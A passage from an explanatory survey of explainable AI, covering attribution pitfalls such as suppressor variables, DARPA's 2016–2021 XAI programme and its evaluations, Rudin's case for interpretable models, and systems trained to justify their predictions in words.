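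Researchers have also built real pairs of this kind. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the finished picture shows the network's behaviour on every input it can receive. One network came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and drew a skull. The researchers trained another by ordinary gradient descent to draw the same skull. Each hidden unit's activity can also be shown as a picture, and these pictures differed radically between the two networks. The evolved network built the skull from well-organised parts, while the trained one had split single concepts into redundant pieces and tangled them with other concepts.

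*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) compares networks by which inputs they internally represent as similar to one another. It finds that networks computing exactly the same function can be almost uncorrelated on this measure, and that networks computing different functions can be highly correlated.

### Is the difference idle?

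A sceptic could reply that a difference no input can reveal does not matter. If the table and the rule always give the same sum, someone who only wants sums has no reason to care which one the machine uses.

The sceptic is right about someone who knows that two networks agree on every input, but hardly anyone can know this about large networks. It is easy to test all 100 pairs of single digits, but there are 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers (counting those that start with zeros), and a million tests would cover at most one in 100 trillion of them. A table containing only the tested pairs would pass every test, and so would the rule, but they would give very different answers for an untested pair. Knowing which mechanism a network uses is therefore valuable evidence about how it will handle inputs that nobody has tried.

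*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that SHAP can give different explanations for decision trees, linear models and neural networks that make the same predictions. If SHAP uses the same definition and baseline each time, exact scores can differ only if the models' outputs differ somewhere. The models agreed on the decisions that people compared, but not on all the outputs that SHAP used.

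Retraining can also reveal differences between networks that agree on every input. Suppose the developers of the adding machines decide that 3 + 0 should now equal 4, and train both networks on that one example by adjusting only their output weights. In the table network, only the unit for 3 and 0 is on, so its weight rises from 3 to 4 and the other 99 answers stay the same. In the rule network, gradient descent divides the correction equally between the weight for a first digit of 3 and the weight for a second digit of 0. This causes 18 unintended changes, such as 3 + 5 becoming 8.5 and 7 + 0 becoming 7.5. Which network a developer would prefer depends on whether they wanted the lesson to spread to similar cases or to correct a single entry.

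Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, rewrote trained language models without changing their predictions. An attention head, the component that determines how much each word draws on each of the others, multiplies two sets of weights together. Doubling one set and halving the other leaves the product unchanged but changes the gradients for both sets. Developers sometimes use the size of these gradients to decide which heads to remove to make a model smaller. Kim used this procedure to remove 22 heads from each of two versions of a model that classified the sentiment of film reviews. The two versions had made identical predictions, but four of the 22 heads removed were different. Afterwards one version was right 94.84% of the time and the other 50.92%, which is about chance.

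Kim treats this as a fault in ranking heads by raw gradients and proposes rankings that avoid it. The two versions were also much more alike than a table and a rule. The case is still a clear counterexample to the idea that networks with the same outputs now will remain interchangeable later. Networks that compute the same function can also differ in how sensitive they are to noise, as *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) finds in its analysis of simple linear networks. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that tangled internals also make large models worse at generalising and at learning new things, but their own evidence comes from networks that each draw one picture.

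To tell whether a network uses a lookup table or a rule, researchers have to test its internal states, as in the swap that made Claude name rugby instead of soccer. A developer who is about to retrain the model may need such tests.

### A feature that only cancels noise

Dependence is also a poor guide to what counts as evidence for a decision. Suppose the correct label y is either 1 or −1, the feature x2 is noise unrelated to y, and the feature x1 is y + x2. A model that outputs x1 − x2 is always right because it uses x2 to remove the noise from x1.

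If the label is 1 and the noise is 3, then x1 is 4. With a baseline of (0,0), occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give x1 a score of 4 and x2 a score of −3. If the noise is −3 instead, x1 is −2 and the scores are −2 and 3. The output is 1 in both cases. Nobody could predict the label from x2 alone any better than by guessing, but somebody reading the scores in the second case would think that x2 was the only evidence for the correct answer and that x1 was evidence against it.

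Statisticians call a feature like x2 a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) uses this example with one sign reversed and adds a medical one. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model has to use age to judge whether a reading is high. An attribution may then give age a large score, and a doctor could easily conclude that the model treats old age as a sign of the disease.

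Most common methods give suppressors credit. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derive the scores mathematically for a simple problem with two features, and most of the methods they study fail. Haufe and colleagues list LIME, integrated gradients, counterfactuals and both versions of SHAP among those that fail. Filling in removed features with realistic values doesn't solve the problem, because x2 still gets credit for how much it improves the prediction once x1 is known. Tests that remove a feature and measure the loss of accuracy don't detect this error either, because removing x2 does make the model less accurate, so a method that scores x2 highly passes.

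Editing x2 alone changes the output, so one could defend the scores by saying that the model does use x2. But if the noise itself changes in the world, x1 changes with it and the output stays the same. Whether the model "relies on" x2 therefore depends on whether x2 means the number someone enters or the fact behind it, a distinction made by Janzing and colleagues. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) adds that x2 does carry information about the label once x1 is known. It also concedes that it is hard to estimate how often suppressors distort explanations in practice.

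The ambiguity matters most for features like sex or race. Suppose a badly worded test lowers the scores of one group of job applicants by ten points. A hiring model that adds ten points back for that group will depend on group membership, and so will a model that favours the group. An auditor can't tell correction from favouritism by looking at the scores alone, and needs to know how the test scores came about.

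Haufe and colleagues want researchers to state formally what an explanation is for and then design methods to match. One existing method, Pattern, relates the output of a linear model to each feature separately. In the example above, it gives x2 a score of zero because the output always equals the label, which is unrelated to the noise. Others have extended Pattern to some non-linear models. It is more useful to a scientist looking for signs of a disease. It would be less useful to a patient whose age a clerk had mistyped, because the error would change the result even if Pattern gave age a score of zero.

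Image explanations have a related problem. In a well-known case, a map for a classifier of horses and cars highlighted a photographer's watermark, and researchers separately found that the watermark was typical of one class. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that people have wrongly combined these two findings into proof that such maps reveal what a model has learned. It concludes that the maps mainly highlight what stands out visually. Haufe and colleagues describe a controlled study in which explanation methods highlighted certain image features even when those features appeared in none of the training images.

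### Whether the decision was wrong

A loan applicant who appeals a refusal needs to show that it was a mistake. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that standard explanations can't establish this, even when combined with sound common sense. They distinguish two kinds of mistake: the applicant would have repaid the loan, or the applicant's features, properly assessed, put the risk below the lender's own threshold.

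Suppose someone learns from a counterfactual explanation that they would have been approved for a loan if they had owed £50 less. They may reasonably object that £50 should never decide the matter. If they are right, the lender's model is wrong about one of two nearly identical people, but the mistake could just as well be the other person's approval. Or suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. This odd result suggests that the model's estimates are off somewhere nearby, though perhaps not by enough to change any decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such conflicts between an explanation and common sense establish only that there is an error somewhere in the neighbourhood, and almost every model has errors somewhere. Common sense can also be wrong, since a lender has good reason to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently,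 however similar they are otherwise.

They propose three kinds of evidence that would be better grounds for an appeal. One comes from retraining the model with different random seeds and other equally defensible settings. If 30 of 100 such models approve the applicant and 70 refuse, at least 30 must be wrong about this person, whichever answer is correct. A model from the same process therefore has at least a 30% chance of getting the case wrong. That is a reason for a second look, but it does not prove that the refusal was a mistake. If all 100 refused, that would not prove the refusal right either, because they could all have learned from the same flawed data.

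Another kind of evidence is an error in the applicant's record. Suppose the lender's file says the applicant has been in the job for eight months, and the applicant can prove it is fourteen. The network gives 0.12 for the corrected record instead of 0.73, and a lender that trusts its model has no good reason to maintain the refusal. This test also changes the input, but it works as an argument because the applicant has evidence from outside the model of which input is true. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to see the data held on them and to try a limited number of alternative inputs themselves.

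The remaining kind is relevant information that the model never received. A student accused of cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. No test on the existing features could show how much this evidence should count, so somebody has to judge it. Freiesleben and colleagues say that European data-protection law arguably gives people a right to all of this already. They accept that providing it would cost lenders money and might expose trade secrets.

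They deliberately set aside objections based on discrimination, where a test on the input can sometimes settle more. In the loan example, the applicant can show that the lender broke its own policy on addresses by changing the postcode and running the network again, without knowing the true risk of default or anything about the hidden units.

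## DARPA's Explainable AI programme, 2016 to 2021

In August 2016, DARPA invited researchers to build systems that could explain their decisions to the people who depend on them. A refused applicant who changes the postcode and runs the network again has to work out the explanation alone, and DARPA wanted the system to do more of that work. The call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes two users, neither of whom would need to know anything about machine learning: an intelligence analyst whose software recommends activity to investigate, and a test operator who has to decide how to use a new autonomous system on future missions.

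In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a set of slides for prospective bidders, programme manager David Gunning listed six questions that a user might ask. The first two were "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?". The other four were about when the system succeeds, when it fails, when the user can trust it and how to correct an error. A user can't answer these four from a list of scores for one refused loan, even an accurate one, because they concern the system's behaviour over many cases.

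DARPA's definition of explainable AI was equally broad. According to Gunning and Aha, it meant systems that "can explain their rationale to a human user", show their strengths and weaknesses, and give the user a sense of what they will do next.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a progress update (Gunning, 2017), illustrated the programme's aim with a picture of a cat. An existing system outputs the label "cat" with a probability of 0.93. The system DARPA wanted would also report that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws, and would include an image of a telling feature.

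This explanation may mean that the label depended on the whiskers, which anyone could test by covering them. It may mean that the network contains something that detects whiskers and uses the result, which could be checked only by examining its internal activity. Or it may only mean that fur, whiskers and claws are good grounds for calling an animal a cat, whatever the network did. Even as a justification it is incomplete. Dogs also have fur, whiskers and claws, so it does not answer a user who asks "Why not something else?"

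### Three strategies and twelve teams

DARPA suggested three strategies and let bidders combine them or propose others. One of these, "deep explanation", meant changing a neural network to learn features people can understand, or adding a part that generates explanations. A team led by Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that its system could explain that an object was a bicycle because it had both. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, trained networks to justify their answers in words.

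"Interpretable models" meant using a different kind of model, one whose structure people can follow. One of DARPA's examples was the Bayesian rule list, a short series of if-then rules that an algorithm learns from data. A team at the University of Texas at Dallas worked on decision trees and related models that handle probabilities.

"Model induction" meant experimenting on a finished model and inferring a simpler one that approximates it. DARPA's example was LIME, then a few months old. Software from the company Charles River Analytics also looked inside the network. It searched for concepts that users had defined, systematically included or removed them, and built a causal model of how they affected the output.

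Model induction does not change the original model, so its explanations are always post hoc. As part of this approach, DARPA also suggested that developers might use reasoning and story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning, though these might not reflect how the system actually reached its decisions.

Gunning had told bidders to expect about 8 to 12 development teams, each with $800,000 to $2 million a year. DARPA chose 11, which at those rates would cost between $35 million and $88 million over four years. They started work in May 2017 on two problem areas. In data analytics, a system picks out events of interest from video, images and text, and an analyst has to separate real finds from false alarms. In autonomy, a system learns to control something such as a simulated drone, and an operator decides which tasks to give it. Five teams worked only on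 data analytics, three only on autonomy and three on both.

A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA wanted it to summarise existing theories, turn them into a computational model that could predict how well an explanation would work, and check those predictions against the other teams' results. William Clancey, who had found forty years earlier that MYCIN's rules taught students little, co-wrote one of the team's essays.

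### How DARPA planned to measure explanations

The US Naval Research Laboratory was the programme's evaluator. With help from the psychology team, it drew up a framework for experiments in which people would do a task under four conditions:

- with the explainable system, but without its explanations;
- with the explainable system and an explanation for every decision;
- with the explainable system and only part of each explanation;
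- with a state-of-the-art system that could not explain itself.

This is a sensible design. Comparing the same system with and without explanations shows what the explanations contribute, and the partial versions help show which part is responsible. Comparing the silent version of the explainable system with the ordinary system shows whether making it explainable reduced its performance.

Besides the accuracy of the model itself, Gunning and Aha list five measures of an explanation's effectiveness.

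| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Explanation goodness | How well the explanation meets criteria fixed in advance |
| Satisfaction | The user's rating of its completeness, accuracy and usefulness |
| Mental model | Whether the user understands the system and can predict its decisions in new situations |
| Task performance | How well the user does the task that the system supports |
| Appropriate trust and reliance | Whether the user knows when to trust the system and when not to |

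None of the five measures compares the explanation directly with the computation that produced the decision. The test of the user's mental model comes closest, because someone who can predict a system's decisions in new cases has learned something true about what those decisions depend on. Satisfaction mostly measures how plausible the explanation seems. Task performance is a flawed measure because, as Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out, even unfaithful explanations can help users do better.

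The 2016 version of the list had no entry for goodness, and its fifth item was "correctability", meaning whether users could find and correct the system's errors. DARPA marked this item as extra credit and expected that correcting errors would be beyond most techniques of the time.

### Results and changes of plan

In *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) looked back on the work as it ended. All four had worked on the programme, two as its managers, one as leader of the evaluation and one as technical support to DARPA, but they are frank about what did not go to plan.

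The teams tested their explanations on about 12,700 people in three main rounds of evaluation, one in the first phase and two in the second. Researchers guided about 1,900 of the participants through the experiment, in person or by video call, and the other 10,800 worked on their own, for example through Amazon's crowd-work site Mechanical Turk. This was a lot of testing for a field in which developers often relied on their own judgement of what looked like a good explanation. However, the retrospective does not combine the studies into an estimate of how much explanations helped.

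The original plan would have made such an estimate easier, because in the second phase every team was supposed to work on common problems set by the evaluator. Gunning and colleagues write that it soon seemed more valuable to try many approaches in many domains, so the programme dropped the common problems. It thereby lost its best chance to compare the three strategies. If one team's labelled neurons help people with photographs of bicycles and another team's method helps them with a strategy game, nobody can tell which strategy is better.

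The Naval Research Laboratory developed a system for scoring the programme's user studies on their task, participants, hypothesis, data collection and analysis. A high score was a reason to trust a study's result, even if the result was that the explanations had made no difference.

The psychology team did not produce its computational model either, which Gunning and colleagues call "a bridge too far". The team instead produced descriptive models of the steps from receiving an explanation to understanding, performance and trust. These helped the evaluator decide what to measure, but they could not predict, as DARPA had first wanted, whether a particular explanation would work before anyone tested it on people.

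The retrospective's main conclusion is that there is no universal solution, because different users need different explanations. A doctor would explain a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board. Gunning and colleagues think systems that can adjust their explanations to the user are still far off.

They do not name a later DARPA programme that would pursue the same aim. The programme's direct legacy was the XAI Toolkit, a public collection of its software, papers and lessons. One team also applied its tool for inspecting sabotaged training data to a dataset from TrojAI, a project of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA.

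### Oregon State's comparison of explanations

One of the programme's clearest experiments came from Oregon State University. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared two kinds of explanation, separately and together, with no explanation. The 124 participants were mostly students. None was studying computer science or had taken a course in AI, but 97 had played at least ten hours of strategy games.

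The AI controlled a tank in a simple game the researchers had built for the purpose. At each decision it had to attack something in one of four quadrants. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies were damaged. It had learned to play by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself according to the resulting rewards.

Such a system normally estimates one number for each action, the total future reward it expects. Anderson and colleagues split this number into six types of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one, and trained a separate network to predict each type. For an action a in situation s, the total is

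Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

The system chose the action with the highest total. Explanations called reward bars showed all six numbers for each of the four possible actions. Unlike Shapley values, the bars need no baseline, and they add up to the exact total that determined the choice. They are faithful to this last step but don't show how each network arrived at its number.

The other kind was a set of saliency maps, which the researchers made by perturbation. They changed one property of an object at a time, for instance by turning a friend into an enemy or altering an object's health by 30%, and recorded how much each of the six predictions changed. Brighter colours marked the objects and properties that mattered most.

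Each participant worked through 14 decisions in a two-hour session. They predicted what the AI would attack, then saw what it did and whatever explanation their group received. At the end, they described in writing how the AI made decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions mainly for four basic ideas, worth 25% each.

People who had seen both kinds of explanation described the AI better than people who had seen neither. A difference that large would arise by chance about once in 200 experiments (p = 0.005). Considered separately, the reward bars had clearer benefits (p = 0.012) than the saliency maps (p = 0.086, above the usual limit of 0.05). Part of the gain may be less impressive than it looks, because one of the four ideas was that the AI tries to maximise its score, and 36 of the 46 people who mentioned it had seen bars of predicted score.

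The bars also exposed a fault in the AI. It often predicted heavy penalties for hitting its allies even when it was attacking an enemy, because it had sometimes attacked allies at random while it was learning. Only eight participants noticed, all of them among the roughly 60 who had seen the bars.

The predictions were much less encouraging. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next and did not improve during the session in any group. At the fourth decision 77% of participants were wrong, compared with the 75% expected from picking a quadrant at random. Everyone who saw only the reward bars got the tenth decision wrong. At the sixth, ninth and eleventh decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best.

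Too much information seems to have been part of the problem. The people with both explanations ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Having both explanations also added more time than the sum of what each added alone. One participant with no explanation correctly guessed that the AI would attack the enemy with the least health, while some of those with both tried to consider everything they had seen.

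*From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*, a later review of this work by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, concluded that some combinations had strengths but none was clearly best. The game was small and the session short, so the exact pattern may not carry over to other systems. But the experiment shows that an accurate explanation can improve people's general descriptions of a system and still leave them unable to predict what it will do next.

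The researchers wondered whether the AI was hard to understand because it had no model of its world to explain. They built another AI, for a version of the game StarCraft 2, that predicted the consequences of possible moves before choosing one. They showed its predictions to 11 people, who made 48 statements about its reasoning that drew on the explanations. Another 11 people, who saw explanations of an AI that did not look ahead, made 20 such statements. The groups were small, but the difference suggests that a system's design affects how well anyone can explain it.

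### Does explainability cost accuracy?

The programme began from the assumption that accuracy and explainability conflict. DARPA's call described "an inherent tension" between them, with deep learning often the most accurate and least explainable method, and decision trees the least accurate and most explainable. A chart showed the methods scattered along a downward slope, with neural networks at one end and decision trees at the other. Gunning labelled explainability "notional" in his slides, and he and Aha describe the whole graph the same way. DARPA therefore never presented the chart as data, although the call states the tension as a fact.

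Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called the idea of a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth and used DARPA's chart as the main example. The chart has no units on either axis, and it is unclear which algorithms would reproduce it. Comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with deep learning from 2018 would not be a fair test of interpretable models. The Bayesian rule list, DARPA's example of a promising interpretable model, was partly Rudin's work.

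Rudin's claim is mainly about structured data, that is, tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or income. Rudin argues that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on carefully prepared data of this kind. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Seeing what a model was doing helped the researchers find and correct errors in the data, which improved accuracy far more than changing the algorithm.

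Rudin also objects to explaining black boxes at all when a decision has serious consequences. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and one that agreed in every case could replace the model. The invented loan network could be replaced in this way, because two rules reproduce all its decisions. It refuses anyone who has been in their job for less than a year and lives in the district, and anyone who owes more than a year's income. A lender who had these rules would not need the network, and an applicant could check a refusal without special software.

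However, a model that reproduces another model's decisions is not necessarily a good explanation of it. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the data. A second model could imitate it fairly well using race. Anyone who treated the second model as an explanation would then take race to be the reason for the predictions, although the first model never received it. Rudin prefers to call such imitations summaries of predictions.

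The best-known example in Rudin's paper is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 pieces of information. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with three rules that was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

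The short model also gives clerks fewer chances to make data-entry mistakes. If they enter each item wrongly 1% of the time, a form with 130 items has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one mistake.

The comparison is strong evidence that courts gain little accuracy from a secret and complicated tool. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, because COMPAS is not one. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The example therefore shows that secrecy did not improve accuracy, but not whether complexity would.

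Finding a good simple model is also harder than training a complicated one. CORELS looks for the list of rules f that minimises

(share of training examples that f gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in f)

With λ = 0.01, a further rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them without checking them. It solved the Florida problem in under a minute. Rudin accepts that many organisations lack the expertise for this kind of work, but thinks it is worth doing when a mistake could keep someone in prison.

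Later evidence mostly supports Rudin on tabular data, with exceptions. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a well-known collection of datasets. That is a good reason to try simple models first, but the remaining difference in predictive power could matter a great deal to a large lender.

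*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes two direct tests. In 16 drug-research tasks, opaque combinations of models were more accurate than decision trees and rule lists, though the loss of accuracy from choosing an interpretable model was limited. A study of public-policy problems found no direct trade-off, and also found that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain, which complicates both Rudin's position and DARPA's.

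The size of the penalty depends heavily on the choice of interpretable model. *XNNTab* (2025) compares three black boxes with three interpretable models on seven tabular datasets, using a score out of 1. The better of logistic regression and a decision tree trailed the best black box by 0.015 on one dataset and by 0.19 on another. XNNTab, a neural network designed to be interpretable, matched the best black box on one dataset and was never more than 0.064 behind. XNNTab's own developers produced these figures, and people may disagree about whether their network is as easy to read as a short decision tree.

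Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They cite a recent study by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the presumed trade-off, though they did not set out to compare interpretable methods with black boxes themselves. In their own tests, the methods that do the most to keep a model small took much longer to train. Some methods were consistently better than others at predicting numbers, but none was reliably best at sorting cases into two classes. A developer who finds one interpretable model inaccurate has therefore learned little about the others.

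This evidence does not extend easily to photographs or language, where a single pixel or letter means almost nothing and the network has to construct its own features. Rudin concedes that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that developers can build some interpretability into those networks without losing accuracy. DARPA's assumed trade-off between accuracy and explainability was a poor guide for a lender with a table of incomes and debts, but a reasonable guess about the image recognition methods of 2016.

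Gunning and colleagues moved away from the original assumption. They report evidence from the programme that explainability can improve performance, and suggest that learning to explain its answers gives a network additional training signals, which may help it form better internal representations. They add that this may not hold in all cases. Even where it does, the gain in accuracy doesn't establish that the explanations are faithful. Learning to write about whiskers might help a network recognise cats even if its sentences don't accurately describe how it reached any particular decision.

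### The six questions after four years

The programme produced many answers to "Why did you do that?", including highlighted images, labelled neurons, sentences, rules and examples from the training data. It did much less to establish which of them accurately described the system. Oregon State's game gave a good answer to "Why not something else?" by letting users compare the reward bars for two actions and see which prediction had decided the choice. This worked because the developers had split the reward into meaningful types before training, and most image classifiers have no comparable breakdown to display.

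Gunning and Aha describe promising early work on trust at Rutgers University, where a method explains a decision by selecting the few training examples that would best teach a person the same conclusion. These examples helped people judge how far to trust the model's predictions on familiar kinds of image. Correcting errors remained the least developed part, as DARPA had expected. The Dallas team designed an interface that let users correct its models, and the Berkeley team found that people trusted a system more if it could take their advice. Gunning and colleagues still describe close collaboration of this kind as something for the future.

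The strongest result on recognising when a system fails came from changing what people did with an explanation. Dodge and colleagues borrowed the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s. Participants wrote down what they thought should happen before watching the StarCraft AI play the next few rounds. Afterwards they recorded what had happened, why they thought it had happened, and what they would change.

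In a controlled test, people who followed this procedure reported an average of 13.2 problems with the AI's reasoning, compared with 6.3 for those who did not (p < 0.0001). Those who followed it also found more of the ten known faults, and a larger share of their reports were correct. Both groups had the same explanations, so the improvement came from the procedure. Dodge and colleagues concluded that understanding an AI is a form of learning, and that developers should plan explanations as a teacher plans a lesson.

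## Systems trained to give a justification with each prediction

To train a network to give reasons for its answers, developers collect inputs, correct answers and people's written reasons for those answers. One part of the system produces the answer. A second part receives the activations for the input, usually with the answer, and predicts a sentence word by word. Training raises the probability of the words that people wrote, so these systems have the same weakness as the lender's letter-writer that learned from old letters.

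### Sentences about birds

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, built an early system that justifies its predictions, partly funded by DARPA. They used 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species, each with five descriptive sentences. An accurate description may not explain why a bird belongs to a particular species. For example, "A large bird with a white neck and a black back" fits both a western grebe and a Laysan albatross. Hendricks and colleagues therefore wanted sentences that fitted the photograph and also distinguished the species from others.

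An image classifier, which identified 84% of the birds correctly, turned each photograph into 8,192 numbers. The sentence writer, a recurrent network (one that works through a sequence step by step), received these numbers and the predicted species. Learning to predict the next word of the human sentences taught it to fit the photograph. To make it fit the species as well, the researchers trained another network to guess the species from a sentence alone. During training the writer produced sample sentences, and the guesser's probability for the correct species served as a reward. Altogether, training minimised

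−Σ log p(next word | earlier words, I, C) − λ × E[p(C | sampled sentence)]

Here, I is the image, C is the species, E is the average over sentences the writer might produce, and λ sets the importance of the reward. Choosing a word is an all-or-nothing step without a useful gradient, so training uses a method from reinforcement learning that makes each sampled sentence more probable in proportion to its reward. The guesser identified the species correctly from only 22% of new human sentences, but random guessing would have been right 0.5% of the time.

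The researchers compared the full system with four reduced versions. The first column shows how similar each version's sentences were to people's, with extra credit for unusual phrases. The second shows how two experienced birdwatchers ranked the five versions' sentences on 91 photographs, with 1 as the best.

| What the writer had | Similarity score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Species only | 43.8 | 2.92 |
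| Photograph only | 42.0 | 3.11 |
| Photograph and species | 44.7 | 2.97 |
| Photograph and reward | 51.9 | 3.22 |
| Photograph, species and reward | 56.7 | 2.78 |

The full system came first on both measures, but its lead with the two birdwatchers was small, given that ranking at random would give every version an average of 3. They ranked second a version that never received the photograph and wrote the same sentence for every bird of a species. These two experts found a good general description of the species nearly as convincing as a sentence about the bird in the photograph.

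Hendricks and colleagues also gave the text generator the wrong species labels. When they labelled a cliff swallow or a Baltimore oriole as a painted bunting, a very colourful bird, its sentences included colours that the birds didn't have. The label alone can therefore add a feature to the explanation.

### A cardinal "because it is red"

Suppose nearly all the cardinals in a classifier's training photographs are at garden feeders, and hardly any other birds are. The classifier learns to output "cardinal" whenever a feeder is in the background. Given a photograph of a male cardinal at a feeder, it outputs the right answer, and the system's text generator adds "because it is red", even though the classifier relied on the feeder.

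Suppose a classifier labels a bird a cardinal because there is a feeder in the picture, but the justification it gives is that the bird is red. Redness is a good reason to call the bird a cardinal, but it isn't the reason the classifier used. Anyone could find this out by changing the bird's colour, which would leave the label unchanged, and then removing the feeder, which would change it.

Training would not correct the sentence, because it does well on both parts of the objective. People mention red when they describe cardinals, and the word helps the guesser identify the species. Giving the writer the classifier's numbers does not solve the problem either. Those numbers may contain information about both the colour and the feeder, so the writer can mention the colour even if the classifier relied on the feeder.

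Hendricks and colleagues distinguished "introspection" explanations, which describe how a network reached its output, from "justification" explanations, which describe how the visible evidence fits that output. They chose justification because they thought it would be more useful to people who don't know how computer vision works.

### Pointing at the evidence

In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) collected two sets of explanations written by people. VQA-X has 41,817 explanations of answers to questions about pictures. ACT-X has 54,090 explanations for photographs of 397 activities, which people wrote by completing the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because..."

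The system first answers a question about a picture, then uses the picture, question and answer to give a weight to each cell of a 14 × 14 grid laid over the picture. The weights are shown to the user as a map and determine how much each cell contributes to the sentence justifying the answer. When asked whether a meal was healthy, the system answered "no", highlighted a hot dog and wrote a sentence that mentioned it. It learned where to point from the answers and sentences alone, without training on marked regions.

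When the system's answer was correct, judges rated 45.1% of its VQA-X sentences and 38.2% of its ACT-X sentences as equal to or better than the human explanation. Without the map, the figures were 40.1% and 21.4%. A version trained on plain descriptions instead of real reasons scored 34.5% and 22.9%, so collecting the reasons helped.

Park and colleagues also asked people to mark the regions that justified each answer, and compared these with the system's explanation maps. The rank correlation was 0.34 for VQA-X and 0.39 for ACT-X. The system uses a separate map to reach its answer, and the correlations for that map were only 0.22 and 0.01. Park and colleagues present the difference as a benefit of training on explanations, and the explanation maps do highlight better evidence. But on ACT-X, the map shown to the user must have been very different from the one used to produce the answer. A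 highlighted lawnmower shows the user where a person would look, but the system may have given most of its weight to something else when it chose the answer.

In another test, people saw a picture, the correct answer and the system's explanation, but not the system's answer, and guessed whether the system had been right. It was right in half the cases. Explanations raised people's accuracy from 57.5% to 70.0% on VQA-X and from 51.5% to 80.5% on ACT-X. These are large improvements, but the component that generated the explanations had received the system's answer, so the explanations could reveal it. If a photograph shows someone mowing a lawn and the explanation is about vacuuming, people can tell that the answer was wrong without learning how the system reached it.

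### Tying the words to a driving network

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) tried to connect the sentence to the decision. Their controller predicted a car's acceleration and change of course from dashcam video, using attention to weight each region of the image. The researchers trained the controller first, then froze it while they trained a second model to write the sentences. The training sentences came from crowd workers who watched 77 hours of human driving, imagined they were driving instructors, and wrote down what the driver did and why.

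They compared three designs. In one, the writer had its own attention map, with no link to the controller's. In another, it had to use the controller's map. In the last, it had its own map but paid a penalty for differing from the controller's:

λ × Σ aᵢ × (log aᵢ − log bᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the controller's weight for region i and bᵢ is the writer's. The penalty is zero when the maps are identical.

| Link between the maps | Similarity to people's explanations | Judged correct |
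|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 64.0% |
| Shared map | 66.1 | 62.4% |
| Penalty for differences | 69.5 | 66.0% |

The judges rated 250 clips, so the best and worst designs differ by only nine clips, which could easily be chance. The similarity scores favour the linked designs more clearly. In one clip the controller gave weight to the car ahead, and the linked designs produced explanations such as "because the car in front is moving slowly". The unlinked design's explanation was that the car was turning right.

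Neither measure tests whether the explanations are faithful. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their training sentences are observers' rationalisations, and that nobody can collect true explanations of what the controller was "thinking". Linking the maps improves on the bird system by restricting where the explanation can come from, but it does not determine what the controller used there. If a red light and a lorry's brake lights fall in the same region, the explanation may mention the traffic light when the controller had responded to the lorry. Kim and colleagues also note that some regions with high attention may have no effect on the driving, and suggest filtering those out in future work.

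### Talking like a player

In *Rationalization*, Upol Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues at Georgia Tech (2017) proposed explaining an AI's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior", without trying to report its decision process. They treated this as translation from the state of a game and the latest move into English. In their first study, 53 people watched three robots make identical moves and ranked the robots by how satisfying their explanations were. The robot that gave humanlike reasons ranked first, and the one that only announced its moves ranked second. The robot that displayed the numerical value of its actions ranked last, although such numbers are much closer to how this kind of system chooses.

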